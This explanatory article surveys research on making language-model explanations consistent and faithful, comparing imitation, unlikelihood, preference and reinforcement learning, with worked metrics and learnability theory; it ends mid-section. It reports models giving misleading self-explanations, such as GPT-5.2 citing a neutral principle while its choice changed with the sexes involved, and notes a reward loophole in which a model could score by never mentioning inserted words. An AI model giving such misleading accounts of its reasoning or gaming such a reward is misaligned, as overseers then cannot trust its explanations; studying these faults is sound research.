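# Why training a property of reasoning may need negative examples: imitation, unlikelihood, preference and reinforcement learning compared

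## What is a property of reasoning, and how is it measured?

Training a language model to copy its own most consistent explanations can make its explanations less consistent. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) observed this in a model with eight billion parameters. The same model became more consistent when the training examples paired its best explanations with its worst.

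A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example texts, so that the model imitates them. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to reduce repetitive text, adds a penalty for the probability that the model gives to bad tokens or texts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two outputs for the same input, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model sample outputs and makes each one more or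 less probable according to a reward. SFT uses only good examples, while the other methods can also use negative examples, which are outputs that training treats as worse and makes less probable.

### Properties of one output and relations between outputs

Many of the properties developers want from a model can be checked in a single output, such as whether a reply is polite or the answer to a sum is correct. Consistency and faithfulness cannot, because consistency is a relation between outputs, and faithfulness is a relation between an output and the computation that produced it.

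*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, but answers no when asked whether penguins can fly. Both answers are right, but the second contradicts the explanation for the first. If the model had answered yes for penguins, it would have been consistent with its explanation, but the answer would have been wrong.

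*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives another example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was truthful and, separately, why it was deceptive. Both explanations cited the review's heavy use of positive language. Each reads well alone, but comparing them shows that this evidence doesn't favor either verdict, so neither explanation gives a reason to choose one verdict over the other.

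When a property concerns how written reasoning relates to the computation behind an answer, no amount of output shows that computation directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. If the model's diagnosis changes from one patient to the other, age mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out describes the decision poorly.

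Whether a text has such a property depends on which model produced it. The same sentence can accurately describe one model's decision but not another's. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a word which sways one model may have no effect on another, so they had to build a separate dataset for each model they tested.

Correctness is at best a weak guide to consistency. Admoni and colleagues compared explanations of right and wrong answers from two models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Average consistency differed by at most 1.1 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and which group scored higher varied. Chen and colleagues used a different measure in their 2024 experiments and found a correlation of about 0.10 between consistency and accuracy in their untuned model.

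### What a reader can and cannot judge

In this literature, an explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its answer, either before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it (a post-hoc explanation). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. Later work relies on this distinction.

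Explanation consistency is agreement between what an explanation states or relies on and the model's answers, on the same input or on related ones. Simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs. It differs from faithfulness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of its decision but don't help a person predict its answers.

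Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. In their view, a human rating of an explanation's quality measures its plausibility. Readers also cannot judge consistency across inputs from a single explanation, because they don't see the model's other answers. In an example from the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are correct. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered no, which nobody could have known from the first explanation.

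In the same paper, the researchers collected four explanations for each question, from two models and two ways of prompting. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and a separate test measured how well it predicted the model's other answers. The correlation between plausibility and predictive value was 0.012. The raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not explain such a low correlation.

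*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and a faithfulness score computed from the model's internal activations. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. It also appears to compare models, with larger and instruction-tuned ones scoring higher on both measures, whereas the 2023 study compared explanations of the same answerable question. Both results could hold. Better models may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, even if the more convincing of two explanations for the same answer is barely more likely to be the more faithful one. Picking training examples depends on comparing explanations of the same answer.

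### Four measures

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it has the property, so researchers compute scores from the model's behavior or its internals. Four of these scores recur in the training experiments.

Prediction-explanation consistency (PEX), the measure of Zhao and Daumé, compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the explanation. The model answers a question q with a, for instance that a review is truthful, and the researchers record the probabilities of a and of its negation. The model then writes an explanation e. The researchers put the review and the explanation together into a new prompt and record the two probabilities again. The score is the change in log-odds:

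PEX = log( P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e) ) − log( P(a | q) / P(not a | q) )

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 without the explanation and 0.6 with it. The odds fall from 4 to 1.5 and the log-odds (in natural logarithms) fall from 1.39 to 0.41, so the explanation scores about −0.98. The explanation makes the answer it should support less likely, even though the model would still choose that answer. An explanation that fits both verdicts equally well leaves the odds unchanged and scores zero.

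Zhao and Daumé treat scores below zero as inconsistent and, following an older convention for weighing evidence, scores above 2 as consistent. The upper threshold is high, since an explanation has to raise a probability of 0.8 to about 0.97 to pass it. The lower threshold can also be strict when the probability starts near 1, where a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 scores −0.70.

PEX was originally defined in the other direction, as how much more probable the explanation is given the answer than given the answer's negation. The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule, but estimates of the probability of a whole passage are less reliable and vary with its length, so the experiments use the probabilities of the labels. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt. Across three versions of the prompt, the confidence intervals for the rank correlation between versions lay between 0.21 and 0.60, where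 1 would mean an identical ordering. Zhao and Daumé call this relatively robust, but a fair number of explanations still change rank.

The rank correlation of attributions is computed on a single input, using scores (attributions) for how much each input word contributed to an output. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) proposed computing attributions once for the answer and once for the explanation, then comparing the two. They regard agreement as necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it. Their method took over four minutes per example. Admoni and colleagues replaced it with faster ones, chiefly LIME, which blanks out parts of the input in 500 different ways and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output's probability. This let them score about 428,000 explanations.

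To compare the two lists of attributions they used Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the m input words by their contribution to the answer, rank them again by their contribution to the explanation, and let d be the difference between a word's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Identical orderings score 1, unrelated orderings score about 0, and reversed orderings score −1. With four words, swapping the top two lowers the score from 1 to 0.8. In a test question about sailing, a small Llama model chose "windy", and the words that influenced its choice included "sails" and "windy". Its best explanation, that wind fills sails, relied on much the same words and scored 0.25. Its worst explanation relied more on "calm seas" and scored 0.08.

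Even the good explanation scores far below 1, but the absolute score is hard to interpret because it depends on the attribution method. On the same commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a gradient-based method. The score is more useful for ranking explanations of the same answer than for measuring how consistent a model is.

Simulator accuracy does not use the model's internals. It relies on counterfactual inputs, which are copies of an input with something changed, to show whether the change affects the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range that the arithmetic does not produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and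 "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. An explanation that identified the names as the cause would have let an observer predict that result.

In the 2023 version by Chen and colleagues, a language model writes ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Annotators then judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Questions with no implied answer are excluded. The score, called simulation precision, is the share of implied answers that match the actual answers of the model being tested. As a check, the researchers forced a model to justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test detects bad explanations.

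Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because an observer can often guess the model's next answer without one. Mayne and colleagues therefore have other language models make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation, and divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 points out of a possible 30, a normalized gain of 0.3. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

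How much explanations help depends on who is predicting the model's behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language-model judges. Accuracy rose by about 0.31 on average for a weaker judge but only about 0.15 for a stronger one, because the stronger judge already predicted well without explanations.

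The fourth measure tests whether explanations mention what changed the answer and leave out what did not. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls it the phi-correlational counterfactual test, or Phi-CCT. The researchers insert a word into an input and run the model again. Influence is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if not; mention is 1 if the new explanation includes the word and 0 if not. Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention over many insertions.

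The examples come from a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "exultantly" to a sentence about a class enjoying a field trip changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation cited the word. In a description of a man sweeping the ground, adding "greyish" before "building" changed the model's answer about whether he was outdoors from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but the explanation mentioned only the sweeping. A person would not expect the building's color to matter there, so they would have no reason to think the explanation was inadequate.

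An earlier test counted only the insertions that changed the answer and checked whether the explanation mentioned them. A model could get full marks by repeating its entire input every time. Phi-CCT removes that loophole by counting all four combinations. Suppose 100 insertions turn out like this:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
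| Word did not change the answer | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500, or 0.6. A model that mentioned every word would get no credit. Siegel and colleagues point out that the correlation also depends on how often insertions change the answer, and random insertions rarely do. If only 10 of the 100 words had changed the answer, and the model mentioned influential and harmless words at the same rates as in the table, the correlation would be 0.41. Cheah and colleagues used RL to reward a model for mentioning influential words and leaving out harmless ones. They balanced their data between the two kinds of insertion because, if most were harmless, the model could get most of the reward by never mentioning the inserted word.

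### How common inconsistency is

Most of the explanations that Zhao and Daumé examined were inconsistent by the PEX measure. On the task of spotting fake reviews of TripAdvisor hotels and Amazon products, 85.6% of explanations scored below zero for Mistral-7B, 75.4% for Llama-2-13B and 61.7% for Yi-1.5-9B.

These high rates come from a narrow setting. All three models are small and old, and the researchers found that Llama-2 and Mistral performed close to random guessing on the task before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models to classify reviews alone, with good results, but PEX tests them on reviews with an explanation attached. Some of the lost confidence may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the explanation's content.

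Other measures give lower rates, but each counts something different. On yes/no questions in the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's simulation precision was 81.1% for chains of thought and 83.9% for post-hoc explanations, so roughly one prediction in six was wrong on a task where random guessing would be right half the time. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with normalized gains between 0.11 and 0.37. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were what they call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the counterfactual answer wrong when given the explanation. This criterion excludes explanations that misled only some of the predictors.

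Faithfulness seems to increase with model size, at least among smaller models. Siegel and colleagues found this trend across 75 models from 13 families, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling in size with a gain of about 12 percentage points on its own measure of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues saw the trend in the open Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families but no clear trend among proprietary models. The 62% to 86% range is therefore a poor guide to the largest systems, where the fault is probably much rarer.

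In Mayne and colleagues' data, highly misleading cases still occurred with GPT-5.2 (7.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4%), compared with 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one of GPT-5.2's cases, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose to swerve.

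## Do good examples alone teach a model what to avoid?

A developer can score a batch of explanations and train the model to copy the best ones, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This gives the model some information about what to avoid, even though the training data contains no bad explanations. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so making one text more probable makes others less probable. But SFT gives the developer little control over which texts become less probable, and a bad explanation that resembles the copied one can even become more probable.

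### What the loss pushes down

For a prompt x and an example text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is a sum over the tokens:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

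To get these probabilities, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every token's score appears in the denominator, so the loss also depends on tokens that the example does not contain. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes the gradient on the scores as the model's prediction minus the target. At each position this gives

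∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1 if k is the copied token, and pₖ if it is any other token

Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the copied token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability.

Suppose the next word of an explanation about sailing could be "wind" (0.6), "calm" (0.3) or "rope" (0.1), and the good explanation has "wind". One training step of size 1 raises the score of "wind" by 0.4 and lowers the scores of "calm" and "rope" by 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075. Both alternatives became less likely, although nobody marked either as wrong.

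How far imitation lowers an alternative's score depends only on how probable the alternative already is, not on how good it is. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.8 for "breeze", which would be just as good as "wind", and 0.1 each for "wind" and the wrong word, "calm". The same step then lowers the score of "breeze" by 0.8 and that of "calm" by only 0.1. The probability of "breeze" drops to 0.517, and "wind" rises to 0.353. "Calm" also rises, from 0.1 to 0.13, because it picks up part of the probability that "breeze" lost.

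### How a bad explanation can gain

Whole explanations add a second complication, because good and bad ones usually share a lot of text. Suppose two explanations have the same opening and differ only in the final word, which is "wind" in the good one and "calm" in the bad one. If the model assigns the opening a probability of 0.01, and then assigns 0.6 to "wind" and 0.3 to "calm", the good explanation has a probability of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and the bad one 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003.

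Suppose that SFT on the good explanation raises the opening to 0.02 and moves the two words to 0.7 and 0.2:

| | Opening | Next word | Whole explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, before SFT | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Bad, before SFT | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Good, after SFT | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.014 |
| Bad, after SFT | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The good explanation went from twice as probable as the bad one to 3.5 times as probable, so by that measure training worked. But the model also writes the bad explanation more often, four times in a thousand instead of three. Because the opening became twice as probable, the bad explanation would have become less frequent only if the probability of "calm" had fallen below 0.15.

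The loss itself fell from 5.12 to 4.27, and about four fifths of that improvement came from the opening, which does nothing to separate the two explanations. SFT treats every token of the example alike, wherever the quality lies. (In a loss that depends on the difference between the two explanations, an identical opening cancels out.)

The effect of the extra bad explanations on average quality depends on what they replace. The model's other outputs, about 98% of the total, have become less likely. The average has improved if most of them were worse than the bad explanation, but fallen if most were better than the good one.

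*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports this effect in OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. The researchers used a public collection of dialogues in which people had picked the better of two replies. They fine-tuned the model on only the chosen replies, but tracked the log-probabilities of the rejected ones too. Both rose together, and rejected replies sometimes became more probable than chosen ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for tokens outside the example. The loss has no explicit term for those tokens, but its gradient does lower their scores. A better explanation is that rejected replies gain more probability from what they share with chosen replies, such as the tone and format of a helpful dialogue, than they lose through this implicit penalty.

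OPT-350M was an untuned model, so dialogue was largely new to it and the probabilities of both kinds of reply had a lot of room to rise. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in Llama-2-70B, a much larger model that had already been trained to chat. They had it write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, then sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. Fine-tuning on only the right solutions also raised the probability of the wrong ones, and the two probabilities stayed close together.

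Imitation still raised accuracy on new problems from 55.6% to 65.2%, so it can help even while bad outputs become more likely. A loss that combined DPO with a likelihood term for the right solutions made the wrong ones less likely and raised accuracy to 73.1%. Pang and colleagues suggest that this improvement over imitation came from including the rejected solutions, but plain DPO on the same pairs reached only 61.8%, less than imitation, so negative examples cannot be the whole explanation.

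Ren's later experiments show how the effect develops during training. The model uses the same weights for every text, so learning to copy one reply also shifts the probabilities of others. In Ren's analysis, two forces act on any other reply. One raises its probability, and is stronger the more similarly the network treats it and the copied reply. The other comes from the softmax, which lowers the probability of everything that is not copied.

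To test this, Ren fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred replies and tracked the probabilities of 14 kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. The preferred replies became more probable throughout training. Rephrasings of them and other grammatical replies became more probable at first, then less. Ungrammatical replies, which have little in common with the preferred ones, became steadily less probable from the start. The rise in similar replies reverses because the gradient shrinks as the preferred reply's probability nears its maximum, which weakens the upward pull on similar replies. This fits the simultaneous rise that Hong and colleagues saw, if their training covered the early phase. A developer who stops training early may therefore stop while similar bad replies are still more probable than they were before training.

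Ren also tracked good replies paired with the wrong prompt, each of them the training example for another question. Their probability kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than that of the correct pairing. Ren tentatively suggests that it rises both because these replies resemble the correct one and because the model is trained to copy them for other prompts. The same problem can affect explanations, because a reason that accounts for one answer may explain the next one poorly, and SFT on many good explanations makes all their phrases more likely.

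### What positive examples can settle

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied this question in 1967, using a setting called identification in the limit, in which a language is a set of strings. A learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target, and reads an endless stream of examples that eventually includes every string in the target. After each example, it names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target.

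*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical results. If the stream covers all strings and labels each one as inside or outside the target, then for any countable list of candidates (one whose members can be numbered), some learner succeeds. If the stream has only strings from inside the target, there are quite simple lists on which no learner succeeds.

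One such list contains the rules that an acceptable explanation cites at most one reason, at most two, and so on, plus the rule that there is no limit. The learner has to find the right rule from examples, and an adversary chooses their order. The adversary shows explanations with one reason until the learner guesses a limit of one, which the learner must eventually do because that may be the true limit. It then adds explanations with two reasons until the learner guesses two, and continues this way without end. If the adversary also makes sure that every explanation appears at some point, this is a legitimate stream of examples for the rule with no limit, yet the learner never settles on that rule.

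Guessing "no limit" from the start doesn't help, because if there is a limit, no acceptable explanation will ever show that the guess is wrong.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from good examples alone: every candidate rule needs a finite "tell-tale" set of its own strings that no smaller candidate in the list also contains. The rule with no limit on the number of reasons has no such set, because any finite set of explanations also fits under some limit. With labelled examples, the learner can succeed by guessing "no limit" until it meets a rejected explanation, then guessing one less than the smallest number of reasons in any rejected explanation it has seen.

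A model that writes explanations, however, only has to obey the rule, not name it, which is much easier. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proved that for every countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm that sees only positive examples can eventually produce new strings that all belong to the target language. In the example, the algorithm could write explanations with a single reason, which every limit allows. The general method also works by narrowing what it generates. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it, the algorithm arranges candidate languages that fit the examples so that each is a subset of the one before, and it generates from one far down this chain. Once the target is in the chain, every later language is a subset of it, so any string from those languages is acceptable.

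This reduces variety, since a model that only ever cites one reason never gives the fuller explanations that the rule also allows. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could be both valid and broad, meaning that its possible outputs eventually match the unseen part of the target exactly. They proved that this is impossible for a large class of generators, including models that write one token at a time, when a learner cannot identify the list from positive examples. The result still holds if the generator may miss a finite number of valid strings, provided that its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. With negative examples as well, breadth becomes possible for every countable list. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently proved a similar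 conflict between validity and breadth, using a weaker definition of breadth.

Checking a model runs into the same obstacle as identification. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that reads true statements, can test whether any given statement is among a language model's possible outputs, and has to decide whether all of those outputs are true. The paper proves that a detector with only true statements succeeds on exactly the lists that a learner can identify. If the limit is three reasons and the model sometimes gives five, acceptable explanations won't show that five is too many. If the detector also receives statements labeled false, detection is possible for every countable list, because the detector can report a fault as soon as it finds one of those statements among the model's possible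 outputs.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. Their assumptions support the negative result better than the positive one. The detector has unlimited computing power and time, the data contain no errors, and every statement is plainly true or false. If detection fails under those conditions, it should fail in practice too. But the positive result relies on a stream that eventually labels every possible statement, so it gives no reason to expect much from a few thousand negative examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

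### Which negative examples carry the most information

Some negative examples are much more informative than others. If an explanation may give at most three reasons, a rejected explanation with twenty is consistent with any limit from one to nineteen. A rejected explanation with four reasons and an accepted one with three together show that the limit is three.

Patrick Winston built a learning program on this principle at MIT around 1970. It learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks, including what Winston called near misses, structures that fail to be an arch in just one respect. When shown two uprights touching each other under a lintel, labeled "not an arch", the program could conclude that an arch needs a gap between the uprights. A near miss is informative because only one difference can explain the label. The softmax penalty doesn't isolate a single error in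 this way, because it applies to every alternative at once.

Pairs of a good and a bad output resemble near misses, but pairing is useful only if the learner knows which output is good. Li and colleagues studied pairs in which exactly one string belongs to the target language and nothing shows which. On clean data, a learner can learn strictly less from these pairs than from positive examples. For instance, if two candidate languages have no strings in common, one positive example is enough to tell them apart. No number of unlabeled pairs with one string from each language is enough, because every pair fits both candidates. Preference pairs avoid this problem by marking the better output, but unlike good/bad labels, they don't show whether that output is good.

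Errors in the data can reverse the ranking, making unlabeled pairs more informative than good examples alone. Suppose a learner has to find the only unacceptable explanation. If a stream of supposedly good examples may contain a single mistake, it can include every explanation, so the learner can't tell which one is bad. With unlabeled pairs, every correct pair contains the bad explanation, so the learner can identify it despite any finite number of faulty pairs. This case is artificial, but curated sets of good explanations do contain mistakes, and the scores used to pick them are noisy.

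### The case for imitation

Positive examples teach language models a lot about what to avoid. Models learn grammar from text in which hardly anyone marks a sentence as ungrammatical, and in Ren's experiments ungrammatical replies became less likely from the first training step, even though none appeared in the training data. Code is similar. Zhao (2026) argues in *Why Code, Why Now* that each working program supplies the right token at every position, whereas a pass-or-fail test returns a single bit that doesn't locate the error.

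There is also a general argument, which rests on where the loss leads if training continues. Averaged over the data, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(data) + KL(data ‖ model)

The first part, the entropy, measures how varied the data are and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and is zero only when the two match. So with enough representative data, a sufficiently flexible model and successful optimization, maximum likelihood recovers the true distribution and assigns zero probability to any explanation that never occurs in it.

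This answers the shared-opening example, where the bad explanation became more probable only because training had stopped halfway. Once the probability of "calm" has fallen to 0.001, the bad explanation cannot be more probable than that, even if the model uses the opening every time. Ren also observed that replies similar to the copied ones later became less probable, which is consistent with this.

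On this view, the absence of certain kinds of examples is evidence that the rule excludes them. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths made this precise in 2001 with the size principle. If examples are drawn at random from the target set, each has a probability of one divided by the size of the set, so smaller sets that fit the examples are more likely. Suppose a narrow rule allows 100 explanations and a broad one allows the same 100 and 900 others. An example that fits both rules is ten times as probable under the narrow one, so three such examples are a thousand times as probable. Gold's learner can't use this evidence because an adversary chooses its examples.

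If something is missing from the examples, the strength of that evidence depends on how often it would otherwise have appeared. Suppose the broad rule produced explanations with four reasons 1% of the time. The chance of seeing none in a thousand examples would be about 0.00004, so their absence would be very strong evidence against the rule. If the rule produced them once in a million times, the chance of seeing none would be 99.9%, and their absence would be almost no evidence against it.

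For the same reason, random sampling alone does not overturn the theorems. Kalavasis and colleagues recount and strengthen a result that Angluin proved in 1988. If a list of languages is not identifiable from positive examples in Gold's setting, it remains so when the examples are random draws from an unknown distribution over the target language. The decisive examples can be arbitrarily rare under that distribution. The size principle avoids this problem because it assumes that all members of the set are equally likely to be drawn.

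A curated set of explanations fits that assumption badly. If the developer samples several explanations for each question and keeps only the best, an explanation can be missing because it is bad, because the model rarely writes it, or because another scored slightly higher. Nearly all the good explanations are missing too. A model that matched this data perfectly would write one fixed explanation for each training question, and its behavior on new questions would depend on which features of the retained explanations it generalized. Keeping many good explanations per question would make absence more informative, but the absence of a bad explanation that was already rare would still be weak evidence against it.

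### From the theorems to a pretrained model

None of these theorems proves that SFT will fail on a particular property. They concern the worst case over a list of candidates and describe what happens eventually. Kalavasis and colleagues do show that, for identifiable lists, the chance of naming the wrong language falls almost exponentially with the number of random examples. But the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use this result to determine whether 5,000 explanations are enough.

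The difficulty also disappears when the learner chooses from a finite list of possibilities. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gold showed every such list to be identifiable from positive examples. If the only possible limits were three, five and ten reasons, the learner could guess the smallest limit that fits the examples so far and raise it when an example exceeds it. Pretraining may put a language model in a similar position. The model has already seen a huge range of writing, so a few good examples may be enough to select one familiar style from a modest number. That would explain why imitation works so well for tone and format.

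Kleinberg and colleagues show that a learner that remembers only its latest guess, and not its examples, can fail to find the target language exactly even when the list has only three candidates. Such a learner can handle any finite list if its guess may be wrong about a finite number of strings. A fine-tuned model is loosely comparable because it keeps its weights and not its training texts, but gradient training is so unlike these learners that the comparison is only suggestive.

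The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that good examples alone teach a model what to avoid. Good examples never contradict a rule that is too broad, so the information that excludes it must come from the model's existing tendencies, an assumption about how the examples arose, or examples marked as bad. This matters more for a pretrained model than for Gold's learner, which starts with no tendencies. A developer fine-tunes a model because it already writes inconsistent explanations, and training it to copy good ones makes the inconsistent ones less likely only through the softmax and whatever the model generalizes.

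The theory also doesn't establish that negative examples are worth the effort in a given case. Imitation alone may remove a fault that is common and easy to recognize in the text, such as bad grammar. Inconsistent explanations are a harder case because they often read well and share most of their wording with good ones, so SFT raises their probability along with that of the text it copies.

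## Can demonstrations teach a property that depends on the learner itself?

An explanation is faithful only to a particular model, so one that a person or a different model wrote may be false of the model that learns to copy it. Imitation would also have this problem even if bad explanations looked nothing like good ones. Adding bad explanations from the same source would not fix it, so the problem is separate from the lack of negative examples.

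Researchers first made this argument about knowledge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented it in a lecture at UC Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Yoav Goldberg restated it in more detail that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

### Copying an expert's knowledge

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose the training data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to output facts from the graph. Suppose the data also ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the graph lacks that fact,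 the function has nothing to read off, so the model learns to make things up, even though the example is correct.

Goldberg points out that whoever writes the examples doesn't know what the model knows. If the model knows the answer, copying it strengthens a useful habit. If it doesn't, it may memorize that one answer, which is harmless but useless, or it may generalize and learn to produce plausible answers without knowledge. Developers fine-tune models to make them generalize, so the harm comes when fine-tuning works as intended. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge. It doesn't cover summarizing a supplied text, because whether the summary is right doesn't depend on what the model knows.

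The same applies to refusals. "I don't know" is an honest answer from a model that lacks the fact, but copying it teaches a better-informed model to withhold facts it has learned. Schulman and Goldberg therefore both expected trouble from training small models on ChatGPT's answers, a popular practice in 2023.

Goldberg also accepts the argument about negative examples but treats it as separate from this one. In the Han Solo case, for example, a developer could add "Rogue One" as a wrong answer, but that gives no information about whether this particular model knows the right one.

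Schulman and Goldberg both conclude that truthfulness needs reinforcement learning (RL). When a model has to answer questions itself, invented answers are usually wrong and lower its reward. Schulman thinks that demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty or admit a mistake, but not when to do so. Goldberg goes further and says that developers must use RL for such questions. But RL cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, as Goldberg concedes, so some imitation may have to come first.

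### Labels that match what the model knows

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran an experiment that comes close to a direct test. They asked the pretrained Llama-2-7B each trivia question 12 times and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first copy trained on the correct answer to every question. The second trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the correct answer for the rest. The third trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for questions chosen at random.

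As the test questions became less familiar, the copy trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers, as Schulman would predict, while the copy trained to answer "I don't know" to questions unfamiliar to it abstained more often. The copy trained with randomly placed refusals abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The loss from the previous section explains the difference. Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, and 300 of the examples have "I don't know" as the answer. If those are the 300 it doesn't know, it can lower its loss by refusing exactly when it lacks the answer. If they are chosen at random, refusals make up 30% of the examples on both known and unknown questions, so the model gets the lowest loss by refusing 30% of the time on every question. The demonstrations are worded identically in both cases and differ only in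 how they relate to what the model knows.

So SFT can teach a model when to abstain, contrary to Schulman's division of labor, provided that somebody measures what the model knows beforehand.

RL doesn't guarantee the right behavior either. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

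2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the model learned to guess at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining lost no points, guessing was better only if the chance of being right, p, was above 0.6, and the model learned to abstain.

### Does fine-tuning on unknown facts teach guessing?

Several experiments seem to confirm that training a model on facts it doesn't know does harm. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that their tendency to give false answers rises linearly as they learn them. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly eroded what a model had learned about others, and mixing the old facts back into the training data only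 partly helped.

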